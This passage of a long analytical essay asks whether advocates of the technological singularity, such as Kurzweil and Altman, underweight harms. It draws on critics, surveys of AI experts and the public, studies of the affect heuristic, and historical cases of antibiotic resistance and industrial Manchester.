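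Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, an essay for a philosophy journal, came closest to accusing Kurzweil of explaining harms away. She wrote that he treats moral challenges as "problems to be engineered away". Her main example is the closing dialogue, in which a sceptic named Cassandra asks who will control the new technologies and who will get them. Sarosiek thinks Kurzweil includes Cassandra's doubts only to neutralize them. The exchange she quotes supports this only weakly, because Cassandra just asks whether he expects AI to surpass all human abilities by 2029, and he replies "Correct". Still, Cassandra is an odd name for a sceptic whose doubts readers are supposed to set aside, since in the Greek myth her warnings were true and disaster followed because nobody believed them.

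Sarosiek also describes a harm that would result from the merger working as Kurzweil intends. A device that connects a brain to a computer network could give whoever runs the network access to the user's thoughts, and a government or company could use that access to monitor or even alter them. Better engineering might keep intruders out, but it would not determine who may legally access the user's thoughts.

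Critics with quite different politics found the same weakness in the book, though reviewers choose quotations that suit them, and five reviews, four of them harsh, prove little by themselves. Honigmann called Kurzweil a master of every science except politics. Among other evidence, he cites Kurzweil's statement that 3D-printed guns that scanners can't detect will require "a thoughtful re-evaluation of current regulations and policies". Kurzweil also says that the fear of rich elites hoarding the new abundance rests on a misunderstanding. The Cato reviewer, who broadly shares Kurzweil's dislike of precautionary regulation, worried that this attitude might be naive, and that Kurzweil overlooks governments that would use AI to spy on and censor their own people. This criticism carries more weight because it comes from a sympathetic reader. Kurzweil names most of the harms in the 2024 book, but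 his reassurances don't follow, because he says too little about who would have to act and why they would.

### Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's essay of June 2025 is short enough for a reader to examine every mention of harm. By a hand count, about 120 of its roughly 1,740 words name a harm, which is again about 7%. The matching percentages mean little, since a different counter might include or leave out a phrase or two.

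| Harm | Words | What comes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small misalignments multiplied across hundreds of millions of users | 18 | A forecast about AI agents and robots |
| The loss of "whole classes of jobs" | 13 | Rapidly growing wealth and the new policies it might allow |
| "Safety issues", technical and social | 22 | The need to give people wide access to superintelligence |
| Social media feeds that exploit their users | 43 | A second step, for after someone solves alignment |
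| Concentration of AI in one person, company or country | 9 | An assurance that society is resilient |
| Mistakes, and things that "go really wrong" | 13 | An assurance that people will learn and adapt |

Altman does not mention extinction or deliberate misuse, such as hacking or the design of biological weapons. A generous reader could include both under his phrase "safety issues", but the phrase does not specify what the issues are. The simplest form of the objection is close to correct for these harms.

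Energy use is a subtler case. Altman never calls it a harm, but he reports that an average query to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. That figure is reassuring about a single query, but readers can learn little from it about total use, and Altman's plans would make the total enormous. In a blog post that September, Altman (2025) described his vision of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. A gigawatt running for a day would supply about 70 billion queries at his figure, so he can't want the power mainly for answering people's questions to a chatbot.

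It is harder to judge whether Altman underweights the harms he does mention. They clearly affect his recommendations, since the first step of his plan is to solve the alignment problem and the second includes preventing too much concentration. But he doesn't explain how anyone will do either, or what should be delayed if AI advances faster than alignment. A plan that puts safety first should include an answer to the second question, especially since he begins by announcing that the takeoff has already started.

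Mowshowitz pressed this point in his commentary, asking how Altman proposed to solve alignment and complaining that the essay ignores the technical side of the problem. He also thought the two steps conflict, because if AI systems act on what humanity collectively wants, individual users can't have all the freedom Altman promises them. Somebody would also have to decide what the collective wants. Altman hopes society will soon start a conversation about this, but Mowshowitz accused him of leaving the hard questions to everyone else.

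The two men also disagree about whether people can adapt. Altman writes that they can adapt to "almost anything", and cites how work changed after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replied that people can't adapt to something that kills them, or compete with something that does everything better. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people free to do others, but a sufficiently capable AI could do the new jobs as well. Altman's best answer is that people care about other people and not much about machines, so they will keep wanting some things from humans. Mowshowitz accepts that some activities, such as playing chess against a person, lose their point if a machine takes part. The disagreement then depends on how many paid jobs are like that. Altman gives no estimate, so his comparison with the industrial revolution is weak evidence that people will adapt.

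Altman's longest passage about harm is on social media feeds, which he presents as examples of misaligned AI. Mowshowitz pointed out that the feeds are well aligned with the companies that run them. He wrote that engineers know how to build a feed that serves users better, and that everyone knows why companies don't. On this reading, the harm comes from a business model, so a technical solution to the alignment problem would not remove it.

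Altman faced the problem himself less than four months after the essay, when OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making AI-generated videos and sharing them in its own feed. He wrote in the announcement that he felt "some trepidation". He named addiction and bullying as risks, and described a future in which everyone gets sucked into a feed of worthless videos that an algorithm has optimized to hold their attention. He also wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better, and that OpenAI would discontinue the service if it could not achieve this. Outsiders could in principle check whether Sora met that standard.

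This is a counterexample to the claim that Altman avoids the subject of harm, and it is much more specific than anything in "The Gentle Singularity". But the standard has a weakness, because the app would pass if most users were happy with it, even if a minority became badly addicted. Altman also promised that if users truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help them do it, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint about how such feeds exploit people.

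Other critics concentrated on power. In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, Alex Komoroske, who runs a technology company called Common Tools, wrote that Altman had left out how people would distribute and control the technology. Altman does say that no person, company or country should have too much of it, but he spends only nine words on this, and he runs the company with the most popular chatbot. Komoroske argued that a chatbot that remembers its users builds up a file on each of them that they can't fully inspect, and that a company that needs to keep people engaged has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. He accepted that a few companies may have to run the largest models because they cost so much. He proposed separating the models from the personal data, so that users could take their histories to a competitor.

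Komoroske's argument makes Altman's aim more specific than the essay does. It also shows that "widely available" and "not too concentrated" are different goals. Billions of people could have cheap access to superintelligence through one company, which would fully meet the first goal but defeat the second.

Some critics overstated their case. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up the essay's thesis as AI being "all upside". The table above shows that this summary is wrong, but it is more defensible as a description of the impression the essay leaves. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter for enthusiasts of economic growth, noted that Altman was "hardly a disinterested observer" and meant to persuade as well as inform.

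On jobs, Altman has since gone further than the promise to "entertain" new policies. Mowshowitz had suggested a respectable reason for Altman's earlier vagueness: any serious policy would force people to trade off things they hold sacred, and a leader who named one too early would attract attacks before the choice was unavoidable. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Altman was calling for a programme on the scale of Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. Critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". People can at least debate a call for a New Deal, whereas the 2025 essay mostly explained job losses away by pointing to wealth that did not yet exist.

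### A study of AI executives' writings

Kurzweil and Altman could be unusual. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined a wider group of powerful people in AI, though he did not choose them for their views on the singularity. He listed 19 chief executives, technology chiefs and investors, and looked for blog posts, newspaper articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. He selected 14 of an initial 32 texts, two by each of the seven people who had written most substantially on the subject. The seven included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

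Pérez-Urbina wanted to measure what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. He labelled sentences by whether they expressed or contradicted the doctrine and by how they responded to concerns about AI. He then counted the labels per thousand words, giving some double weight, to get a total *P* for material that supports the doctrine and a total *A* for material that opposes it. A text's adherence score is *P* − *A*. Its balance score is the smaller total divided by *P* + *A*, so it ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly balanced one. For example, if *P* is 10 and *A* is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is one third.

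The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors varied widely. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* scored strongly in favour, while a 2023 speech by Amodei on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against. Ten of the 14 texts combined a vision of a much better or even utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine between their earlier and later texts. Pichai, for instance, leaned slightly against it in 2020, when he was calling for regulation, but strongly towards it in 2025.

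The finding most relevant to the objection is that none of the 14 texts stopped at acknowledging concerns, although acknowledgement was the executives' most common response. In 13 of them, the author went on to manage, justify or resolve the concern in a way that supported the doctrine, often by proposing more technology. Pérez-Urbina considers this pattern insidious because repetition makes a technological fix seem like the natural response to any technological harm.

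The pattern is real but weaker evidence of neglect than he suggests. One of the 13 texts is Amodei's speech, which he himself scored firmly among the critics of the doctrine. Anyone who writes constructively about a danger will name it and then say what to do about it, so that sequence alone can't show whether a response is serious or evasive.

The scoring also assumes part of its conclusion. A sentence that acknowledges a risk adds 1 to *A*, and a sentence that proposes a technological solution adds 2 to *P*. If an executive warns in one sentence that AI could help someone design a virus and proposes better vaccines in the next, he moves towards techno-supremacy overall, however sensible the vaccines are, whereas proposing even a useless law would move him away from it. Acknowledging somebody else's criticism also counts towards techno-supremacy. The scores measure a preference for technological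 remedies, which can be the right preference.

Pérez-Urbina describes the scores as rough guides to where closer reading is worthwhile, and warns that a difference between two texts by the same author may reflect their audiences rather than a change of mind. This is a serious possibility with only two texts per author. He fixed his selection in March 2025, so it does not include "The Gentle Singularity", and his length rule excluded Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who mostly express their views in interviews and short posts.

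Pérez-Urbina's closer reading is more useful than the totals because it separates authors whom the objection tends to lump together. He found that Amodei, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, in an article, share the other optimists' high hopes but deny that technology brings progress by itself, and propose remedies that depend on laws and institutions. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 is at the other extreme. It names the precautionary principle as an enemy and asserts that more technology can solve any material problem. It is the only one of the 14 texts in which Pérez-Urbina found no acknowledgement of any risk, and so the only one to which the charge of omission fully applies.

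## Why might advocates give harms too little weight?

Most advocates of the singularity admit that technology can do harm. Critics have suggested several reasons why they might still give the harms too little weight: religious longing, a belief that nobody can stop the technology, an engineer's habit of mind, money, and a tendency to focus on long-run averages. Psychologists have also found that people tend to judge a technology safer if they like it and more dangerous if they dislike it.

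Explaining why advocates hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. People who sell smoke alarms have a financial reason to say that fires are dangerous, but they are right. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. An advocate's motives do, however, affect how much their word should count as evidence. Suppose an advocate would tell people not to worry 90% of the time if a technology were safe, and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should respond to the reassurance by raising the probability of safety from 50% to only about 53%. The reassurance is very weak evidence, though the arguments that come with it may still be good.

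### A substitute for heaven

The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, in front of hundreds of people he took to be true believers. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), he wrote that they are "too smart to worship God, so they worship tech", which they hope will let them escape their bodies and live forever. The religion scholar Robert Geraci and the philosopher John Gray have made similar comparisons to religion. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba repeats an old joke that calls the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". Some Christians believe that in the rapture, God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

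The historian Michael Bess explains how such a faith could lead to neglect of harms. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, he compares Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin. He thinks all three treat history as an acorn growing into an oak, with an ending that will "make whole the seemingly senseless suffering" along the way. Someone who believes this can regard a disaster as a stage of growth. Bess complains that Kurzweil's vision lacks "a sense of the tragic", and points to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a nuclear war could have cut that history short.

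Kurzweil has said much that these critics can cite. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that he traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it fills the universe. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

However, a likeness to religion is easy to find in any large hope and proves little. Horgan and Bess rely on it, but better evidence would be that the people who most want to live forever also discount the dangers most, or that believers keep choosing later dates when their forecasts fail. Bess also says that grand stories of this kind can never be confirmed or refuted. This is true of a cosmic purpose, but Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI around 2029 can be checked.

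Another difficulty is that religions with a heaven usually have a hell as well. Singularity thinkers have their own in "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment about a superintelligence that punishes people who did not help create it. A religious way of thinking could therefore make people terrified of the singularity as easily as complacent about it. It may explain why both the hopes and the fears are so intense, but not why some people have only the hopes.

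### The belief that nobody can stop it

People who believe a technology is inevitable may disregard its harms when deciding whether to build it. Suppose somebody else will build the technology if one company does not. The world then gets the same benefits and harms whatever the company decides, so the harms give the company no reason to stop.

An advocate who says the harms are coming anyway can't cite benefits such as cures as a reason to go ahead, because by the same argument those are coming anyway too. The case for building is somewhat stronger if it matters who gets there first, since a careful builder might do less damage than a careless one. But in that case people's choices affect the harms, so the advocate can no longer treat them as fixed.

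Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will probably transform society from those who think it certainly will. They put Kurzweil in the second group, along with Altman, who wrote in 2021 of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Fisher and Severini leave aside whether the transformation would be good or bad, so they do not show that people who believe it is inevitable excuse its harms. They argue instead that this belief helps bring the transformation about. Companies and governments that expect someone to build a superhuman machine have a strong reason to be first, and if enough of them race, one may well succeed.

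In a race of this kind, a competitor who stops to fix a problem loses ground, while other people bear most of the damage if it is left unfixed. This incentive alone could lead advocates to neglect harms, even if their reasoning about them is sound.

The forecasts don't justify certainty. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics' extrapolations have also been wrong. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent opponent on this point, argues that growth always levels off, and in 2005 he estimated internet use would settle at around 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%.

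The best reply on behalf of the advocates is that people can believe something is inevitable and still prepare for it, as they do when they board up their windows before a hurricane. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, but he still warned of extinction. Belief in inevitability leads people to neglect harms only when they think a technology's effects are inevitable as well as its arrival. Kurzweil seems to think this when he treats adaptation as something that will happen on its own.

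### Social problems treated as technical ones

The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the term "solutionism" for the habit of treating complicated social questions as neat problems with technical answers. Horgan gives an example from Altman, who said that once people have a really powerful superintelligence, "addressing climate change will not be particularly difficult". Horgan objects that the data centres needed to build it use a lot of energy and water, so the remedy makes the problem worse in the meantime.

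Altman could answer that a complete solution would justify the extra pollution. But climate change is also a dispute about who should pay, and even if a superintelligence designed a very cheap power station, governments would still have to decide what to do about existing coal mines and the people who work in them. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provides a purer example. He has argued that people who stay on Earth will eventually have to cap their numbers and the energy each of them uses, "or we can fix that problem by moving out into space". He treats the question of how to share a limited supply as a problem of rocket engineering.

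Grba finds the same habit in efforts to make AI safe. He argues that technologists tacitly assume a set of straightforward rules can reconcile people's conflicting interests. He criticizes the physicist Max Tegmark, who admits in his book *Life 3.0* that human goals conflict but, in Grba's view, avoids the implication that somebody must deal with present inequalities of power. Even an AI that reliably does what people want would have to favour some people over others when people want different things.

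Pérez-Urbina's study of AI executives is the most systematic attempt to measure this habit, but he counted sensible technical remedies as symptoms of it. The explanation has the same weakness in general, because a technical remedy can make a political problem much easier to solve. For example, chemical companies developed substitutes for the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments still needed a treaty to get rid of the gases, but agreeing on one would have been far harder if refrigerators had still depended on them. To show that an advocate is avoiding a social problem, a critic has to identify the decision that the technology leaves open and show that the advocate has ignored it. Critics can do this for Altman's remark about the climate, but not for every proposal to build something.

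### Money

Horgan, drawing on a book by the astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker, compares the heads of technology companies to nineteenth-century robber barons. He writes that these executives want longer lives as well as money and power, because there is little point in making billions and then dying like everyone else. If he is right, the financial and religious explanations support each other.

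The philosopher Alfred Nordmann offered an explanation that doesn't depend on greed. *Singular Simplicity* (2008) describes large projects in which an electronics engineer and a physiologist have to take each other's claims on trust. Each is sceptical about extravagant claims in their own field, but both want the joint project to succeed, so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". Nobody has much incentive to challenge the project's shared vision. This explains exaggerated benefits better than neglected harms, but Nordmann thought the exaggeration led to the neglect, because a public busy debating imaginary technologies has less time for the problems that real ones are already causing.

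If money biases people's judgement, experts who work for AI companies should trust those companies more than academic experts do. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This difference could also arise because researchers who distrust companies avoid working for them, or because people inside a company know more about its precautions. A study that followed the same researchers as they changed employers would provide stronger evidence.

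*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a sharper difference on a question where money is directly at stake. It surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, and asked whether companies should be able to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of the copyright holders. Of the practitioners, 31% said yes, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since practitioners can advance their careers by building successful products faster, while many members of the public fear that AI will replace them. Yet income had not settled the practitioners' opinions, since 64% opposed a practice that makes their own work easier, and about half thought that AI's overall effect on society was negative.

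These surveys were anonymous, so they are evidence of what people believe. Money may have a greater effect on what executives say in public, where a frank remark about harm can drive away customers or investors. Money is a poor explanation for Good's and Vinge's views, since neither was selling AI when he wrote. Either side can also attribute the other's views to money. Andreessen, for example, has accused company heads who warn about AI of hoping to profit from regulation.

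### Averages that hide the losers

Suppose a new technology makes nine people better off by $20 each and costs a tenth person $50. The average gain is $13, so a chart of the average shows progress but not the tenth person's loss. Looking at long periods can also hide the people who lose, and that part of Honigmann's complaint about Kurzweil and jobs was sound.

The views of the experts in Pew's survey fit the pattern. McClain and colleagues report that 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers over twenty years, but only 39% expected fewer jobs overall, and only 25% were highly concerned about people losing their jobs. These answers are consistent, because new jobs could replace the old ones, but the new jobs may not go to truck drivers. The public was much more worried about job losses in general, though only 33% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers.

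Including the distant future in the average makes present losses look even smaller. If a trillion present and future people count equally, a loss to a billion people alive now affects only 0.1% of the total. Horgan objects to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the trillions of people who might live one day. He thinks it lets very rich men describe their ambitions in space as altruism.

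Some averages hide losers better than others. A few billionaires can raise average income while most people gain nothing, but a few children can't raise the child survival rate much, because each counts only once. Nordmann, a critic of the singularity, notes that child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% during his grandmother's lifetime, from the 1880s to the 1960s. A fall that large must have reached most families. Advocates who rely on figures like this have a good answer to the charge that they neglect harms, but those who rely on total wealth still have to say who will get it. Many people doubt that they will get a share. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

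### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

Riskier activities tend to be more beneficial, because people usually ban or abandon activities that are dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to judge riskier activities as less beneficial. The psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that this judgment was linked to how people felt about an activity. People who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it tended to do the reverse. The suggested cause is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people consult their overall feeling about something instead of weighing its good and bad points separately.

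The 1994 result might also have arisen because people weighed the pros and cons carefully and then gave their overall verdict on both scales. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues ran two experiments to test this explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000).

In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating before the computer began to beep. If students rated riskier items as less beneficial because they had weighed them carefully, hurrying them should have weakened this pattern, but it became stronger. A correlation of −1 would mean that risk and benefit ratings were perfectly opposed, and 0 that they were unrelated. When the correlation was calculated across students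 for each item, it averaged −0.12 without a time limit and −0.37 with one. The average correlation across items for each student changed less, from −0.33 to −0.45, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and then rated them again. Each passage covered only risk or only benefit. For example, students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage contained no information about benefits. The passages moved the intended rating in only half of the trials. In 45% of those trials the other rating moved as predicted, and in 23% it moved the opposite way.

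Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the effect for three of the four kinds of passage:

| What people read | What they re-rated without new information | Average change on the ten-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
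| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Advocates mostly write about high benefits, and reading about these made a technology seem safer. Reading about high risks, which critics mostly write about, made it seem less useful. The second effect was larger, though perhaps only because the passages on risk were more forceful. These results give no reason to think that critics are less prone to the bias than advocates.

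Neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause, as Efendic and colleagues stress. The readers might have reached the second rating by reasoning, or taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Results from students who rated natural gas in a few seconds also may not apply to an inventor like Kurzweil, who has written about the singularity for decades. He fits the theory poorly because he had great hopes for new technology but also thought the odds of surviving it were uncomfortable. Joy fits it better, since his first reading of Drexler left him hopeful and forgetful of the dangers.

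Critics have also misjudged technology's record. Nordmann wrote in 2008 that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated, even in developed countries", but age-adjusted American death rates from both had been falling for years. Horgan claimed in 2025 that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. Yet in 2011 doctors began to use a new kind of drug that blocks signals restraining the immune system, and such drugs have since given some people with advanced melanoma many more years of life. A dislike of technological hype could explain both mistakes, though Nordmann and Horgan may have had other reasons for their judgements.

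Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warns that AI could destroy humanity. According to Fisher and Severini, he thinks temperament explains the difference between optimists and pessimists about technology, and he has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

### What experts and the public expect

AI experts know more than the public about the technology, and most of them have chosen to spend their careers on it. If liking AI made people blind to its harms, experts should be less worried than the public about nearly all of them. McClain and colleagues put the same questions to their experts and to 5,410 American adults, which allows a rough test:

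| View of AI | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| It will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

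The experts were much more hopeful overall, but they were just as worried as the public about bias and inaccurate information, so general approval of AI can't explain the pattern. The two groups differed widely on jobs and human connection. Experts may understand these subjects better, though training in machine learning doesn't help much in predicting the labour market. Three-quarters of them thought that AI would benefit them personally, so they may also worry less about losses that they expect to fall on other people. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

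Expertise and employment can't fully explain optimism about AI either. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The experts had all written papers or given talks for AI conferences and had chosen to reply to the survey, so they do not represent everyone in the field, let alone singularity advocates.

Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, almost the same as in 2024. Greater familiarity has made little difference. The share who had used a chatbot rose from 33% to 49% over roughly the same period, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). The result does not depend on Pew's wording. The economist Max Roser compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are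 negative than positive* (2026), and all five had more negative answers than positive ones.

Loakman and Lin found a similar gap in their mostly European sample, in which 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative. They recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact percentages mean little. The share who expected a negative effect in the future was slightly lower among the public, at 77%, and slightly higher among practitioners, at 51%. Enthusiasts who expected progress to repair the harms would have been less negative about the future than about the present.

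Many AI researchers are hopeful about the technology but seriously worried about its largest dangers. In a large international survey in 2023, 68% of AI researchers thought that machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares researchers with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The median researcher put the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, and the average was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. The audience's estimate was about 50%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and people who build AI for a living are probably less worried.

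Some experts may give low estimates of existential risk from AI because they have never studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety research. If that is the reason, they need better information, and their motives are irrelevant. But their low estimates could also explain their limited exposure, since people who think a danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

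Insiders and outsiders give more similar answers when the questions are more specific. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. These experts expect serious harm, but an expert could give the same answer and still be an optimist about AI. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and few people conclude from this that the world would be better off without aircraft.

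## What does the history of technology show about unforeseen harms?

Antibiotics and factory machines transformed human life, but they also did serious damage. In 2010 the science writer Annalee Newitz used them as evidence against singularity advocates in the io9 article *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*. Newitz had met an enthusiast who expected potato chips to bring "sublime ecstasy" after the singularity because people's senses would be sharper. Newitz compared this to a Sunday-school heaven, where everything people already like gets better and nothing new goes wrong.

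Newitz argues that transformative technologies solve dire problems but also create ones that nobody had imagined. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria evolved resistance, and Newitz claims that in the long term the drug left people "just as vulnerable to disease". Industrial machines did things that had been impossible a hundred years earlier, and pamphleteers predicted an age of leisure. But when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he was shocked by what pollution and factory life had done to the people there. People could prepare for some of these unforeseen problems, but they find it hard to plan while they are looking forward to paradise.

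The essay's argument does not fully support its title. Newitz writes that industry has changed the environment so much that it is only a slight exaggeration to say people now live on a different planet from the one of 1750. If so, a complete transformation has already happened once. The following month, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the industrial revolution was the singularity and was over by the end of 1918. Newitz's cases are therefore a reason to doubt that a singularity would be painless, but not to doubt that one could happen.

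The novelist Cory Doctorow, writing on Boing Boing, agreed that forecasters often expect a technology to advance far enough to benefit them and then stop. Record companies correctly predicted that people with cheap disc players would buy their music again on CD, but not that people would soon copy the discs onto computers and share the songs online. But Doctorow thought the criticism was unfair to novelists such as Vinge, whose stories are about the problems hidden inside solutions.

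### Antibiotics and resistant infections

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant. Most of the world had not yet received any of the drug. Joy also used resistance as an example of a technological surprise, but it mainly surprised people who had not heeded Fleming's warning.

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) estimated that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, which is how many people would have lived if drugs had worked against every resistant infection. Resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths, but many of those patients would have died even with drugs that worked. The toll was slightly lower than in 2019 because social distancing during the pandemic also reduced infections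 other than COVID-19, and University of Oxford (2024) reports that the dip was probably temporary.

These estimates come from statistical models and could be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 countries, in which resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than the models had estimated. The World Health Organization expects about 39 million deaths from resistance between now and 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

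Newitz's claim that people are "just as vulnerable" as before, however, has to be judged against a world without antibiotics. In that world, everyone with a bacterial infection was in roughly the position of a patient today whose infection resists every drug. The claim would be true only if nearly all dangerous infections now resisted nearly all drugs. In 2019 bacteria killed about 8.9 million people, and resistance accounted for 1.27 million of those deaths, or 14%. Even if resistance caused twice that many, most bacterial deaths would have other causes.

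Gregory Armstrong and colleagues calculated in 1999 that infectious diseases killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900, 283 in 1937 and 75 in 1952. Most of this fall came before penicillin, thanks to cleaner water, safer food and better living conditions. But the decline sped up from less than 3% a year before 1937 to more than 8% a year afterwards, when doctors got sulfa drugs and then penicillin. At the earlier pace, the rate in 1952 would have been about 185, which is 110 deaths per 100,000 higher than it was. That difference is a rough estimate of the new drugs' effect, though other improvements may explain part of it.

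Drug-resistant infections now kill more than 39,000 Americans a year, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026). That is about 12 per 100,000, so resistance has reversed perhaps a tenth of the gain. It could reverse more, because surgeons and cancer doctors rely on antibiotics to protect their patients from infection.

The burden has also moved from the young to the old. The GBD collaborators found that deaths from resistance more than halved among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by over 80% among people aged 70 or more. Among children under 15, annual deaths from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, fell from 8.4 million in 1990 to 3.5 million in 2019. Vaccines and clean water caused much of the decline in child deaths.

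Many people still die because they can't get antibiotics. The collaborators estimated that better hospital care and better access to these drugs could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. The gain from using the drugs less looks much smaller. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 10% less use worldwide would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, which is 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. The estimate comes from differences between countries, which are weak evidence of what would happen if one country cut back. Still, Newitz's description of people trying to "undo the damage that penicillin did" is misleading if much of the world needs more penicillin.

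### Life in early industrial cities

Newitz has a much stronger case about Manchester. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick published the average age at death in the city and in Rutland, a small farming county:

| Class, including families | Manchester | Rutland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals and gentry | 38 | 52 |
| Tradespeople (in Rutland, also farmers) | 20 | 41 |
| Labourers and mechanics | 17 | 38 |

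By this measure, a labourer in Rutland did as well as a gentleman in Manchester. The averages are low because many of the dead were small children, not because adult labourers typically died at 17. Engels quoted a report that more than 57% of working-class children in Manchester died before age five, compared with 20% of children in the higher classes. Around 1840, life expectancy at birth was about 25 years in Manchester and about 41 in England and Wales as a whole.

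The economists Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon estimated that smoke from industrial coal use accounted for about a third of the extra mortality in British cities in the 1850s. Sewage and overcrowding probably accounted for much of the rest.

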